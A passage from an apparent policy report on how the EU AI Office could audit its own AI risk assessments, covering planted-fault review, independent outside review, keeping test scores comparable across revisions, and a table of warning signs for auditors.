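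Scoring can't help with the rarest events, so assessors have to forecast earlier events on the same path, such as the first theft of a software company's signing keys with an AI model's help.

### Planted faults and outside review

The AI Office can extend SaferAI's check with falsified probabilities to a whole test report. Someone outside the team copies the report and adds ten faults, such as a wrong model version, an interval calculated for 200 runs instead of 20, or a threshold dated after the test. The reviewers know they will sometimes receive a faulty copy, but not when. The organiser keeps a sealed list of the faults and destroys the copy before anyone makes a decision.

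If the reviewers find 7 of the 10 planted faults and 14 real ones, they probably catch about 70% of all faults. The report would then have contained about 20 real faults, of which about 6 remain. With only ten planted faults, the detection rate could be from 40% to 89%, which puts the real total between 16 and 35. The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder, because the people who made them didn't notice them.

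The report on the third joint exercise contains an error that would suit such a trial. In the statistical analysis, one of the two hacking models performs worse as the temperature setting (the randomness of its answers) rises, and the other is unaffected. The key findings have the two models reversed. About 70 people contributed to the report, so having many contributors does not remove the need for a reviewer to compare the summary with the results.

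Outside review is also necessary because reviewers from inside the AI Office share its assumptions. According to a notice from DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial (2025), a purchasing unit of two ministries, the British government gave SaferAI a contract of about £63,500 in October 2025 to review the risk assessment methods of the government's own institute, AISI. There was a single tender, and the stated justification was an absence of competition "for technical reasons". The results don't seem to be public.

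An unpublished review can still improve AISI's methods, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust them. The AI Office should commit, before it knows the result, to publishing the review under the same redaction rules as an assessment. It would also need a reviewer other than SaferAI for biological and chemical risks, because SaferAI is one of its contractors in that area. The reviewer should rebuild several past estimates from the raw logs. The Code's yearly assessment of a provider's safety framework covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the provider followed it, and a reviewer could check the same two things about the AI Office's procedure.

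### Changing a test without losing the comparison

The AI Office will want to improve its tests, but every change makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. As with retired tests, side-by-side runs on the same models preserve the comparison. Suppose the contractor adds automatic defenders to the 20 company networks (illustrative figures):

| Model | Old test, out of 20 | New test, out of 20 |
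|---|---|---|
| Model M's predecessor | 3 | 2 |
| Model M | 6 | 4 |
| Best model so far | 12 | 8 |

The new scores are two-thirds of the old ones, so the old capability threshold of 10 corresponds to 6 or 7 in the new test. The assessors choose 6 for now, because three models are too few for a precise conversion and a threshold that is slightly too low only creates some extra work. The workshop's experts also have to reconsider the threshold, because a model that breaks into 6 defended networks may be more dangerous than one that breaks into 10 undefended ones.

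The contractor should change only one thing at a time. If it added defenders and replaced the hacking tools in the same week, nobody could tell which change had lowered the scores.

Side-by-side runs require access to old models, which providers often withdraw. The AI Office can ask providers to keep one earlier version available to evaluators. It can also include at least one open-weight model in every comparison, since nobody can change or withdraw the Office's copy. If someone later finds an error in the scoring rule, assessors with complete logs can rescore old runs without repeating them. Signatories must keep documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and the same minimum would be sensible for the AI Office.

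If a template field is redefined, the new definition should get its own field name, and assessors should fill in both fields for a year. For example, if the AI Office changed "central estimate" from the result calculated from the middle values to the average, the estimate of Model M's risk before the incident would rise from €31 million to €37 million even though the model hadn't changed.

Every procedure, test and template needs a version number, a date and a list of changes with reasons, as the Code requires for Model Reports. METR (2025) published a copy of its example safety framework that shows the changes from the previous version, so readers don't have to compare two long documents. A correction that keeps scores comparable could change version 2.0 to 2.1, while one that makes them incomparable would lead to version 3.0. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing the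 Code about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. The same interval would suit the core of the reference procedure, but individual tests will need replacing much sooner.

### Warning signs for an auditor

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reopened an assessment for a year | Nobody watches for the triggers | Name a person for each trigger; compare past incidents with part 12 of each report |
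| Incident reports never change an estimate | Staff file them without reading them against the risk model | Require the old and new figure for a named step, or a written reason for no change |
| Many estimates fall just below the threshold | Assessors adjust inputs to reach a convenient result | Have a second team estimate the inputs without knowing the threshold |
| Two teams agree on nearly every file, but kappa is close to zero | The files are too easy | Add cases near the threshold |
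| Two teams reach the same decision from very different inputs | Errors cancel out | Compare the inputs one by one and clarify the rule |
| A model looks safe in one language but also fails harmless tasks in it | The assessors mistake inability for safety | Report harmless tasks separately; retest after each new version |
| An automated grader is far more lenient than people | It misreads the task or accepts partial harm | Rewrite its instructions; have people grade a larger sample |
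| Scores jump in the month when a test changed | The test changed, not the models | Run the old test on the same models |
| Events that assessors call "unlikely" happen half the time | Overconfidence | Show the assessors their scores; widen their ranges |
| Reviewers approve every report without corrections | They have too little time or don't want to offend colleagues | Plant faults; bring in a reviewer from outside |
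| The summary and the results contradict each other | Different people wrote them, and nobody compared them | Have a person who wrote neither trace every claim to its evidence |
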